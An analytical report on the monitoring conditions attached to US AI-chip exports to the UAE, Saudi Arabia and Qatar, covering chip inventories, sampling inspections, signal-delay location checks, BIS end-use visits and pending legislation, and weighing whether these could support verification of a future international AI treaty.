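# Monitoring in US data-centre deals and the verification of a future AI treaty

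## The deals, the treaty they might serve, and the argument that links them

Since 2024 the United States has let companies in the Persian Gulf, mainly in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, buy advanced AI chips on condition that they accept some form of monitoring. Most of the terms are secret, but officials, companies and analysts have described reports to Washington, checks on customers, inspections, and data centres operated by American firms. The United States mainly wanted to keep China from obtaining or using the chips. A treaty limiting AI development would need similar monitoring, because its members would have to know what computing power is in each other's territory and what it is being used for. The question is whether such a treaty could adopt anything from the Gulf deals, or whether other states would refuse monitoring accountable only to Washington.

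### Chips, licences and training

An AI chip is a processor built to do many simple calculations at once, as large AI models require. Nvidia, an American company, is the leading designer. Its A100, H100 and GB300 are successive generations, each much faster than the last. The largest owners of AI chips are hyperscalers, cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle that fill data centres with chips and rent out the computing power. Renting that power over a network from another place is called remote access.

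Under US law, exporters need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, to ship the most powerful chips to certain countries. BIS can attach conditions on who may hold or use the chips and what the holder must report. A buyer who breaks the conditions risks losing the next shipment. *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) calls this threat Washington's strongest tool, because owners have to replace AI chips every three to five years.

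The same chips can train an AI model or run it. In training, thousands of chips work together for weeks or months, using a vast body of data to adjust billions of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model performs well. The size of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Running the model means applying the finished weights to users' requests, which a data centre can do in many small, separate batches. The weights are a computer file that can be copied to another country, so a treaty meant to prevent a dangerous model from being created has to detect the training. The number of chips in a building sets an upper limit on how much training could happen there, but it does not show whether the chips are training a model or running one.

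### The deals, 2024 to 2026

The earliest Gulf arrangement was a contract between two companies, Microsoft and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company whose chairman is also the UAE's national security adviser. In April 2024 Microsoft (2024) announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, together with an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement". Despite the agreement's name, the US and UAE governments had only a consulting role. By Microsoft's later account, it holds both companies to US standards or better in cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection and "know your customer" checks, which verify cloud customers' identities. Chavez (2025) adds in *U.S. AI Statecraft* that a joint committee of the two companies is meant to meet quarterly to review compliance.

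Neither company had released the text by October 2025, when Chavez wrote. Outsiders know about its enforcement largely from Microsoft executives quoted and paraphrased in Reuters' *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024). They said that G42 would have to check who was using Microsoft's technology and keep Chinese firms from training AI systems on it. Microsoft could impose financial penalties, pursue them through arbitration in London instead of the Emirati courts, and seize G42's assets in many countries. At the time, the US and UAE governments had no direct agreement on the transfers, and the Republican chairman of the House foreign affairs committee complained that the executive branch had not properly briefed Congress.

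The agreement also covers less than its reputation suggests. Chavez reads it as applying only to the parts of G42's data centres where Microsoft itself runs its Azure cloud, so G42's projects on other companies' technology appear to fall outside it. The arrangement is an early case of operator custody, in which a trusted company runs the chips and controls access to them. The initial number of chips was modest. Microsoft says those it brought into the UAE under Biden-era licences were equivalent to 21,500 A100s, and that licences from September 2025 allowed the equivalent of 60,400 more.

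The governments made their own agreement in May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi. The visit produced a framework, the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, and a plan for a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Around the same time, the Commerce Department dropped the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a tiered system of limits on chip exports. (It formally repealed the rule only in November 2026, in a rule on remote access that WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes.) Older rules still required a licence for chip sales to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. In the US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that American companies would operate the data centres and that the agreement contained strong guarantees against diversion, the movement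 of chips to a place or owner that the licence does not allow. According to the same release, the computing power is reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers.

Very little of this can be checked. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) is four paragraphs long. It refers to "robust US security standards" without naming one, and promises a working group within 30 days to implement and monitor the framework. The group's first interagency meeting took place on 26 March 2026, ten months later, according to a State Department note reprinted in UAE Preferred's *US-UAE AI Acceleration Working Group Deepens Ironclad Partnership*. Even the size of the deal comes from unnamed sources, cited in Reuters' *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, who said the UAE might import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year.

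On 19 November 2025, the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised two Gulf companies to buy chips themselves. G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company founded that May, could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS was to monitor compliance on an ongoing basis. Unlike in the Microsoft arrangement, a state-backed company in the host state would own the chips.

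The change in quantity was small, though. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimates that 35,000 such chips fill a 100-megawatt data centre, a fiftieth of the size of the planned Abu Dhabi campus. Six months before the approvals, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy suggested that a Gulf company with more than about 400,000 H100-equivalents would be on its way to data centres as large as those leading AI developers use. They count a GB200, the GB300's predecessor, as about 2.5 H100s. At that rate, each approval covers about 87,500 H100-equivalents.

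Delivery was slow. Humain received at least some chips in December 2025. The UAE's ambassador confirmed a "first batch" in May 2026 but gave no number. Two months later, a new rule let G42 receive chips without a licence. According to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026), this exemption ends in April 2027 unless G42 becomes an American company or Commerce renews its status. BIS therefore had little time to learn from monitoring chips that G42 itself held under licence.

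The deals have kept growing. In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced plans for about 27,000 more chips, some for an unnamed American customer. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) notes that such plans still depend on US export approvals. On 23 November the US government approved 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar. Up to 200,000 will go to data centres owned by American companies and the rest to a Qatari state company, as The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) reports.

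### What is public and what is secret

The public record includes the buyers, dates and maximum quantities of the November 2025 approvals. It also shows that the buyers have security and reporting duties, but not what those duties are. The published statements do not specify how often BIS receives reports, whether the reports list individual chips or customers, or whether American officials may enter the buildings and on what notice. People who described the wider bilateral deals to Bloomberg declined to give the specific conditions, according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, who favours the sales, called the requirements a "vague mandate" in January 2026 and asked Commerce to publish them so that chipmakers and data-centre operators could invest with confidence.

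The closest thing to a list of the licence terms is a forecast Chavez wrote a month before the approvals. He said that licences for both countries were expected to forbid Chinese-origin technology and personnel and to require logging, audits and rights of inspection for the United States. If the licences do contain these terms, they require much more than paperwork. But he also observed that neither the Abu Dhabi campus nor Humain's projects with Amazon and Nvidia had any publicly known counterpart to the Microsoft–G42 agreement.

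Official enthusiasm also calls for some caution. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* claims that G42 is piloting a "Common Operating Picture", a system that gives American partners a real-time view of US chips in the UAE and cryptographically tracks every program on the cluster. In its note on the March 2026 meeting, the State Department said only that G42 and its partners were "exploring" the system. The embassy's page is more recent, so a pilot may well have begun since then, but the page gives no test results, and an American under-secretary quoted there calls the framework voluntary.

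### The treaty that does not exist

No treaty restricting the development of advanced AI exists. Proposals for one vary, but they usually target the training of the most capable models, which supporters fear could help someone build weapons of mass destruction or could escape human control. A typical proposal would ban training runs above a certain number of FLOP, or allow them only with permission and under supervision. Some would also limit how many chips a state may gather in one place. Any such limit gives states a reason to cheat. A government that stops while its rival secretly continues gives up its position for nothing, and from the outside, a data centre training a forbidden model can look much like one serving a chatbot. A treaty would therefore need verification, which means checking whether a party has kept its promise, using evidence the checking side has reason to trust. Proposals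 usually focus on checking chips because they are physical objects made by a handful of manufacturers, and they need buildings and a lot of electricity, whereas anyone can copy a file of weights or a training method.

### The argument for inheritance

Several people have claimed that the Gulf deals will outgrow the Gulf. Chavez thinks they could become "prototypes for future U.S. AI engagements". Soliman calls the November approvals a blueprint for any nation that wants to build AI infrastructure. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters in 2024 that he expected the talks to end in a regulatory regime for more companies than his own and G42. What all three describe is a larger American system. The claim that a treaty could take over the monitoring goes a step further, and the argument for it is a reconstruction from partial statements like these. It needs five premises:

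1. The deals produce reliable information about chips and their use, and working routines for gathering it.
2. That information bears on what a treaty would restrict.
3. Governments other than Washington could believe it.
4. States would accept such monitoring on their own soil.
5. The rights, equipment and records could pass to a body that is not Washington.

A treaty body could take over the whole arrangement only if all five premises hold. A reader who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the full conclusion about a 33% chance. A weaker conclusion requires much less. If the deals only teach engineers and officials how to monitor a large cluster, and the lessons are relevant to training, a treaty body could copy the methods and build its own system, even if no foreign government trusted the data BIS had collected.

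For the information to be reliable, someone has to check the companies' reports against the chips themselves. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wanted any good deal to include robust verification as well as regular reports on where the chips are and how the buyer protects them. The Commerce Department's statement establishes the reporting requirement but leaves open whether BIS checks what the companies send.

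Even if the reports are accurate, they may not cover what a treaty would need to verify. The Gulf conditions are meant to keep chips and computing power out of Chinese hands, so enforcing them depends on knowing who holds the chips and who the customers are. A treaty would also need that information, because nobody can enforce a limit on training without knowing where the large clusters are. But an Emirati data centre could satisfy every condition against diversion, with all its chips accounted for and no Chinese customers, and still train a model far above a treaty's limit. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy note that even American cloud companies have limited visibility into how their customers use the chips.

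Getting other governments to believe the information is a separate difficulty, because so far very few parties receive it. Licence holders report to the US government, and under the assurance agreement Microsoft and G42 each answer to their own government. The published terms give no role to a third state, meaning a government that is neither the United States nor the host. China, for instance, would have to take the word of American companies and officials about data centres in a country friendly to the United States. Even accurate records would do little to reassure China if it suspected that the US government could alter them or leave things out.

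The Gulf gives some reason to hope that states will consent to monitoring. The UAE Embassy points out that American customs officers already carry out inspections and enforce US law at a facility in Abu Dhabi, and presents this as a reason to trust the country with chips. But the UAE accepts conditions in return for chips, which it badly wants and cannot make. A state that produces its own chips, or already has plenty, lacks that motive. The UAE's consent also has limits. At the March 2026 meeting, its officials said that they meant to align with American standards while preserving their "sovereign decision-making". Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, who want Washington to keep the power to cut off supplies, concede that foreign governments will try to avoid this dependence.

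The last premise concerns ownership. Microsoft's right to penalise G42 comes from a private contract to which a treaty body is not a party. The rights of BIS come from American export law and from licences that the US government can grant, change or make unnecessary, as it did for G42 in July 2026. Equipment would be easier to hand over than these rights, since a device that logs a cluster's activity can in principle send its log to a treaty body as well as to the US government. The records would be harder to hand over than the equipment because they are likely to contain the business secrets of American companies and their customers, and both the US government and the host state would have reasons to keep them from an international staff.

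## Counting and locating chips

Chip accounting means the records and checks used to establish how many chips exist, where they are and who holds them. It is the simplest part of the monitoring in the Gulf and has five steps. Only the first step is well documented for the chips that G42 and Humain may buy.

| Step | What it establishes | What is public for G42 and Humain |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed quantity | The most chips the buyer may receive | Up to 35,000 GB300-equivalents each |
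| Delivery record | How many chips arrived, and when | Some for Humain by December 2025 and a "first batch" for the UAE by May 2026, without numbers |
| Inventory by serial number | Which chips should be in which building | Reporting duties, but not whether the reports list individual chips |
| Physical check | Whether the listed chips are there | A forecast that the licences would allow audits and inspections |
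| Repeated location check | Whether the chips have stayed there | The UAE Embassy's claim that G42 is piloting a real-time view of US chips |

Even the first row may be out of date for G42, which has not needed a licence since July 2026. The reporting terms may not have been settled when the Commerce Department approved the sales. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that BIS was "engaging" with both companies about the requirements.

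Every check after delivery depends on the inventory. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes a central registry that lists each chip's unique identifier, its buyer, and the building or country where it is in use. The registry needs updating because chips fail and operators replace them with chips that have different serial numbers. Even an honest operator will have some discrepancies, so a verifier has to know how many are normal before treating one as suspicious. BIS could learn this from the Gulf if the companies send it a record for each chip.

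### Whether server racks are easy to count

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, defended the Gulf deals in May 2025 by pointing to the size of the hardware. In a post quoted in The National's *Trump AI diplomacy*, he wrote that it was "not like diamonds smuggled in a briefcase" and that a security agreement with a "trust but verify" approach would easily deal with the risk of diversion. On this view, an official can walk through a data centre and count the racks.

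Smugglers elsewhere have moved chips in large quantities. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that illegal shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 that go straight into a data centre. In November 2026 the server maker Gigabyte confirmed that machines found in a Shanghai data centre had originally gone to a customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*.

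A criminal case from March 2026 bears more directly on counting. The US Department of Justice accuses three people of sending an American manufacturer's servers to China through a company that was supposed to be storing them. When the manufacturer came to audit the stock in August 2025, the defendants allegedly showed its staff thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas of the real ones. Fortune (2026), which identifies the manufacturer as Supermicro, reports that cameras allegedly filmed one defendant and an accomplice using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. A Commerce Department inspector also visited later, and he saw the same dummies, according to the account of the indictment in The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war*. If these allegations are true, a government inspection failed at the task that Sacks thought easy.

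None of these cases concerns chips sold under the Gulf deals. The replicas stood in a warehouse, where nobody expected them to run, whereas in a working data centre an inspector can ask for a machine to be switched on and run a test that only a genuine chip can pass. A cloud company such as Microsoft would also notice quickly if a rack it was renting out stopped working. Sacks's argument is therefore reasonable for chips in daily use under a trusted operator, but weak for chips in storage, in transit or waiting for a building to be finished. Any programme that delivers tens of thousands of chips will have some in these situations.

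### Checking a sample

An inspector who can recognise a real chip does not have to examine all 35,000. Suppose that 350 of them, or 1%, have disappeared. The inspector draws 300 serial numbers at random from the inventory and asks to see each chip. Each draw has about a 99% chance of landing on a chip that is still there, so the chance that all 300 are there is about 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times:

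1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The inspector therefore finds at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. The size of the site hardly affects this result. A sample of 300 works equally well at a site with 350,000 chips and 3,500 missing, which should make it easier to extend the method from one Gulf company to many countries.

The share of missing chips matters much more. If only 35 of the 35,000 are gone, the same sample has only a 26% chance of including a missing one, and the inspector would have to check about 2,900 chips to get back to 95%. Four visits, each with a fresh sample of 300, would raise the chance to about 70%. A treaty body could probably accept this risk, since 35 chips are of little use for training a leading model.

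Nvidia's GB300 racks hold 72 chips each, so 35,000 chips fill about 486 racks. To check a random sample of 300 chips, an inspector would have to visit about 220 of those racks. If the main worry is that someone has removed whole racks, the inspector would do better to check one chip in every rack, which takes about 486 checks.

All of this assumes that the inspector, not the host, draws the sample, that nobody moves chips between rooms during the visit, and that the inspector can tell a chip from a replica. If 350 chips are missing, the chance of finding a gap falls from 95% to 26% when the inspector recognises only one replica in ten, and an inspector who only reads stickers might recognise none.

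### Locating a chip by signal delay

Avellar (2026) points out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that inspections are expensive and that BIS has a small budget and outdated technology. It would therefore help to be able to confirm remotely, between visits, that the chips had not moved. GPS is poorly suited to this because satellite signals may not reach the inside of a data centre and, according to IAPS, anyone can fake them with equipment costing about $200.

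IAPS prefers a method that measures delay. A trusted server in a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip an unpredictable number. The chip signs the number with its private key, a secret code stored inside it, and sends the result back. The landmark checks that the signature came from that chip and measures how long the exchange took.

Suppose a landmark in Abu Dhabi receives the chip's reply 5 milliseconds after sending a request. The signal had at most 2.5 milliseconds to travel each way. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so over fibre the chip is at most 500 km away. Some links, such as microwave relays, come closer to the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. No signal can travel faster than that, so the chip is at most 750 km away by any route. The real distance will usually be much shorter, because cables bend and the network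 equipment and the chip take time to respond.

This is a strong result for the Gulf deals. The nearest Chinese territory is more than 2,000 km from Abu Dhabi, so even a much slower reply would rule China out. But the area within 500 km of Abu Dhabi includes Qatar, Bahrain and part of Iran as well as the Emirates. Measurements from several landmarks narrow the area, and IAPS puts the method's precision at about 10 to 1,000 km, depending on how it is done. The method cannot show which of two neighbouring buildings a chip is in, and verifying a treaty that limited the number of chips per site would require that information.

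A dishonest owner can delay a chip's reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* observes that added delay only enlarges the area where the chip might be, which would itself look suspicious. IAPS warns about dark fibre, spare cable that an owner can use privately to avoid public internet congestion. Such a connection could fool a system that converts delay into distance using typical internet speeds. The 750 km limit would still hold, because it assumes the fastest signal that physics allows.

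The weak point is confirming that the chip itself sent the reply. If an owner extracts the private key from a chip, an ordinary computer near the landmark can sign the numbers while the chip runs on another continent. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this the main security issue for such location checks. The method also relies on the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, to keep the key secret and block altered versions of itself that might reveal the key. The manufacturer must also have recorded correctly which key belongs to which chip.

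How safe these assumptions are depends on who might cheat. IAPS thinks the method would deter most smugglers, but that technically advanced adversaries could still manipulate it. In the Gulf, the likely adversary is a company or a smuggling ring. Scher and Thiergart are concerned with governments that have large budgets, their own chip laboratories and years to work on a single model of chip. A location check could therefore be good enough for BIS but still need better hardware before rival states relied on it.

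A chip that is switched off cannot reply, so signal delay cannot show where it is. Avellar notes that the method also offers little visibility during shipping and storage. She suggests checking signal delay first, then sending someone or asking for a live video tour if a result looks odd. Video is cheaper than a visit, but a host can stage it or fake it with AI.

Avellar also argues that export enforcement is a chance to test tools for later international agreements. Her argument is persuasive for signal delay. IAPS estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. A treaty body could install its own landmarks and take its own measurements, so it would not have to trust Washington's. It would still have to rely on Nvidia for the list that matches keys to chips.

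### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

No American law yet requires exporters to verify the location of their chips in this way. BIS came close with the AI Diffusion Rule, since repealed, which granted one type of authorisation only if the buyer could verify that the chips had not left the approved country. According to a policy paper on rebuilding.tech, BIS named signal delay as a possible way to do this.

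The Chip Security Act, introduced in the House in May 2025, would go further. Its introduction came in the same week as the Gulf announcements, according to Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home*. The bill would require advanced chips to have a security mechanism before export and exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. It does not prescribe a mechanism. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), drawing on MIT Technology Review, lists inspections, sworn statements by companies and signals from the chips as ways to comply. Sworn statements are much weaker than the other two, because the government would still be relying on reports it hasn't checked.

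The Chip Security Act is meant to locate chips and does not require a way to disable them. *The Chip Security Act*, a Center for AI Safety Action Fund campaign page supporting the bill, quotes a clause that says the bill may not be read as requiring "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The distinction matters to foreign buyers and to the Chinese government, which suspects American chips of having hidden functions.

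The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026, and the Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill. By November the Trump administration had discussed the chip measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Congress was still considering the bill on 3 December, when Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) cited Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI. He put the chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass at up to 65%.

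The industry's main objection is that the technology is not ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, saying its requirements were new, untested and possibly unworkable, according to Infobae. "Untested" is a fair description of a rule that would apply to millions of chips held by unwilling owners, but "unworkable" is harder to defend. Transformer reports that a demonstration with H100 chips had already succeeded. Two sources told Reuters in 2025 that Google's parent company, Alphabet, uses something similar to track its own AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply. He has no written confirmation and an obvious interest in the claim,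 and Nvidia did not comment on it.

Nvidia's own conduct has since weakened the objection. On 30 November 2026, under scrutiny over chips that had reached China, the company said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that customers can use the tool to prove the identity and location of their chips, that the records are used in BIS audits, and that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

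The tool began as a way for customers to monitor the health of their chips. A program on each server collects data and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. For the two newest generations of chips, the tool adds attestation, a cryptographically signed statement from the chip about its identity and configuration, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The same article notes that Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start or how audits will establish location. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company has not disclosed any penalties for customers who fail to comply.

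The effect on the Gulf is uncertain. The new requirement does not apply to American hyperscalers with data centres in Abu Dhabi, because they are not foreign neoclouds, and it is unclear whether G42 and Humain count as such. Still, the announcement means that many foreign companies will have to run a location system that BIS will use in audits. No such system existed when the deals began. If BIS compares the system's results with physical checks and publishes the error rates, a future treaty body would have evidence about how well such systems work.

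### The chips that are not on the list

Sampling and signal-delay checks cover only the chips on a list. An inspector who draws serial numbers from an inventory can discover that a listed chip is missing, but cannot draw a chip that was never listed. Similarly, a landmark server cannot authenticate a chip whose key it does not have. A state could therefore declare a million chips, hide another hundred thousand and pass every inspection of the declared ones.

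BIS can largely avoid this problem in the Gulf because its list begins with the sales it approves, whereas a treaty would have to begin with the chips that already exist. Scher and Thiergart would locate all AI chips at some starting date, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring the factories, and then monitor the chips continuously. If the starting inventory misses many chips, even years of perfect monitoring afterwards will not correct it.

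The Gulf records would fill in very little of that inventory. They cover licensed exports to a few states and leave out chips inside the United States, which need no export licence. They also leave out chips made in China and those that American companies sold abroad before the deals. Sales records would not always help with the rest, because they may name the wrong customer. CSIS repeats an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

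*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses estimates from the research group Epoch AI to show how large the gap is. Of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China and could not assign the remaining 3.4 million to any of the large owners it tracks. Epoch knew less about where the chips were, and had identified the facilities that house just 15% of them. The approvals for G42, Humain and Qatar add up to 370,000 chips, less than 2% of the world total.

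Locating chips would be easier under a treaty than the 15% figure suggests, because Epoch worked from public sources and looked only for large sites, while a treaty would oblige its members to declare theirs. The remaining difficulty would be finding chips that a government chose not to declare. Koopmanschap and Barten think this part of verification would fail first as the computing power needed for a violation falls. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Running at 40% of their top speed for 100 days, 10,000 H100s would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the threshold at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Several hidden sites could also share one training run.

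If the treaty controlled new chip production, hidden chips would matter less over time. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only chips hidden at the start would be a problem, because no new ones could join them, and that this stock would lose value as the chips wore out and better ones replaced them. They think tracking chips from the factory is feasible today because so few companies can make the essential parts. The Gulf deals offer little practice in this, since their monitoring begins when a chip is sold to a particular buyer.

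Scher and Thiergart observe that export controls make verification easier by keeping AI chips in fewer countries. Large sales to the Gulf make it harder, because a treaty would then also need the cooperation of the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. But if BIS keeps good records, those three may be among the easier countries to inventory, since most of their advanced chips will have arrived under an American approval that lists the buyer and the quantity.

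## Inspectors and operators on site

Somebody has to be in the building to tell a working chip from a dummy or to see how the racks are wired together. At a Gulf site, that could be a visiting US export official or an employee of the American company that runs it. A treaty organisation would send its own inspectors. These people have different rights and report to different readers.

| | US export control officer | American operator's staff | Treaty inspector (hypothetical) |
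|---|---|---|---|
| Who sends them | BIS, usually from an embassy or consulate | Their employer | The treaty body |
| Who consents | The company that receives the chips, often as a condition of the sale | The site's owner, by contract | The host state, by joining the treaty |
| What they may see | The exported goods and the records about them | Whatever their daily work requires | Whatever the treaty's inspection rules allow |
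| Who gets the report | BIS | The employer, which reports to BIS where a licence says so | The treaty body and, through it, the member states |

Commerce Secretary Lutnick's promise that American companies will run the Emirati data centres concerns operators and barely addresses inspection. Operators' staff are on site every day, replacing failed chips and maintaining the network, and they can usually see which customer account is using which machines. But their employer wants to keep its customers and its export licences, and BIS is supposed to check that company too. A treaty body would want the operator's records, and would also have to inspect the operator because foreign governments might not accept its word.

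### How an end-use check works

BIS calls its visits end-use checks. A pre-licence check establishes before shipment whether the buyer is genuine. In a post-shipment verification, an officer visits the buyer after delivery to see whether the goods are there and in permitted use. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) describes the routine for post-shipment verifications. BIS specialists search shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky shipments. An export control officer makes the visit, and a specialist then rates the result as favourable, unfavourable or unverified.

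An "unverified" rating can mean that the company would not cooperate, or that the officer could not enter the building or work out what had happened to the goods. BIS can put the company on a watch list without proving a violation, and any future licence application is then examined more closely. A buyer who wants more American chips therefore has a good reason to cooperate. A treaty body would have nothing to sell, and its members would have to agree in advance what happens when a state refuses a visit.

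The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, all but 54 of them after shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Officers based at American embassies and consulates did about 88% of them. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported that there were 12 such officers in June 2025. If 12 people did all of that work, each made about 135 checks in the year, or slightly more than one every two working days. This pace may be fine for confirming that a machine tool is in the right factory, but it leaves no time to count a large cluster. At ten minutes a rack, two people would need about a week to check one chip in each of the 486 racks that hold 35,000 GB300s.

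The officers also covered large areas. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge*, a single officer was responsible for all of South-East Asia and Australia. Staffing has improved since June 2025. Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the bureau had 25 enforcement officials overseas and asked for money to raise the number to 65. The same budget would increase its enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669. Kessler justified the request by saying the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger".

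The Inspector General found problems that more officers alone would not fix. Of 642 post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, 99 had stayed open in BIS's tracking system for months or years. Nobody had carried out 23 of them. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year, and in 13 cases staff had not put Chinese parties with bad results on the watch list. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, partly because the tracking software cannot alert anyone to an overdue check. These were failures of BIS's own record-keeping, so they could also spoil a check in Abu Dhabi, even though China is a much harder place for American officials to work than the Gulf. BIS has accepted the auditors' recommendations.

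The annual total does not show how often officers have visited Gulf data centres, because it covers every kind of controlled product. It could include checks on chips that Microsoft already had in the UAE, but not on those that the Commerce Department approved for sale to G42 and Humain in November, because the fiscal year ended on 30 September 2025.

### The Data Center Validated End-User programme

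In October 2024 BIS published a much more detailed plan for inspecting foreign data centres. Under its Data Center Validated End-User programme, a data centre that passed a review could receive AI chips without a separate licence for each sale. Approval applied to a particular site, and a shipment had to match the name and address in the approved entry (Crosby and López-Casero, 2024, *New Data Center Validated End User Authorization*). Silicon UK presented the programme as a way to ease sales to the Middle East, and quoted an official saying it would limit the quantity and type of chips each data centre could receive.

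The rule (Federal Register, 2024) required applicants to list current and potential customers, unless the law or exceptional circumstances prevented it, and to describe any ties to organisations on American blacklists. They also had to explain their security, their network and how much computing power each intended use needed. A committee with members from several US departments would judge the application.

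The committee would also consider whether the host government had given assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology, and a company that wanted approval had to get its government to approach the Commerce and State Departments. But the right of entry came from the company, because the Bureau of Industry and Security required each applicant to agree to on-site reviews by US officials.

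Twice a year, an approved data centre would send BIS its inventory, the dates chips arrived, the names of the recipients, and a list of customers describing what each was doing. Officials could review the records on site. A treaty body would similarly want declarations of inventory and use, and the right to check them on site. But the BIS conditions lapsed if the chips stopped needing a licence, although BIS could still review the older records. A licence requirement can end quickly, as G42's did in July 2026.

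It is unclear whether BIS ever approved a data centre under the programme. The companies on its list when the rule came out, such as Applied Materials in China, held an older type of authorisation that covered only China and India. BIS expected about ten applications. After little more than three months, the AI Diffusion Rule split the programme into a "universal" and a "national" version. A notice about export filing codes, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025), records the change. The Trump administration later dropped the Diffusion Rule, but the data-centre programme remained in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when the rule on remote access removed it, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also reports the removal.

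The new rule makes suppliers do more of the checking by requiring them to obtain information from foreign data centres about how they vet customers. If a data centre refuses, BIS will presume that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. Treaty drafters could still copy the 2024 text, which is public and fairly precise, but they would need evidence from real inspections to know whether it works.

### The draft rule of March 2026

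Before removing the programme, BIS had tried to write official visits into a wider rule. On 5 March 2026 Alper and Nellis of Reuters described a draft whose conditions grew with the size of the purchase. Even an installation of fewer than 1,000 chips could need a licence unless the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software that stopped them from joining a larger cluster. Foreign companies that wanted up to 100,000 chips would need their government to give assurances to the US government. According to the document, Washington had already required these of Saudi Arabia. Installations of up to 200,000 chips could also require visits from US export control officials. For 200,000 or more, officials were considering whether to require security guarantees or investment in American data centres.

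On these figures, a purchase of 35,000 chips by G42 or Humain would have required assurances from a government but no site visit. Under the draft, inspections of such sites would therefore still have depended on the terms of each licence, as they do now.

The condition on small installations is more relevant to a treaty. A thousand H100s running at 40% of their top speed would need almost ten months to reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A site of that size matters mainly if its owner can link it to others, which the software was meant to prevent.

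The draft ran to 129 pages and was the bureau's sixth version, according to Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House*. A White House official told Axios that the draft did not reflect what Trump had said about export controls, and an industry source called it "diffusion 2.0". Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, told Reuters that the rule could reduce chip diversion to China. But he thought its worldwide scope raised concerns that the administration was more interested in bargaining power over allies than in security.

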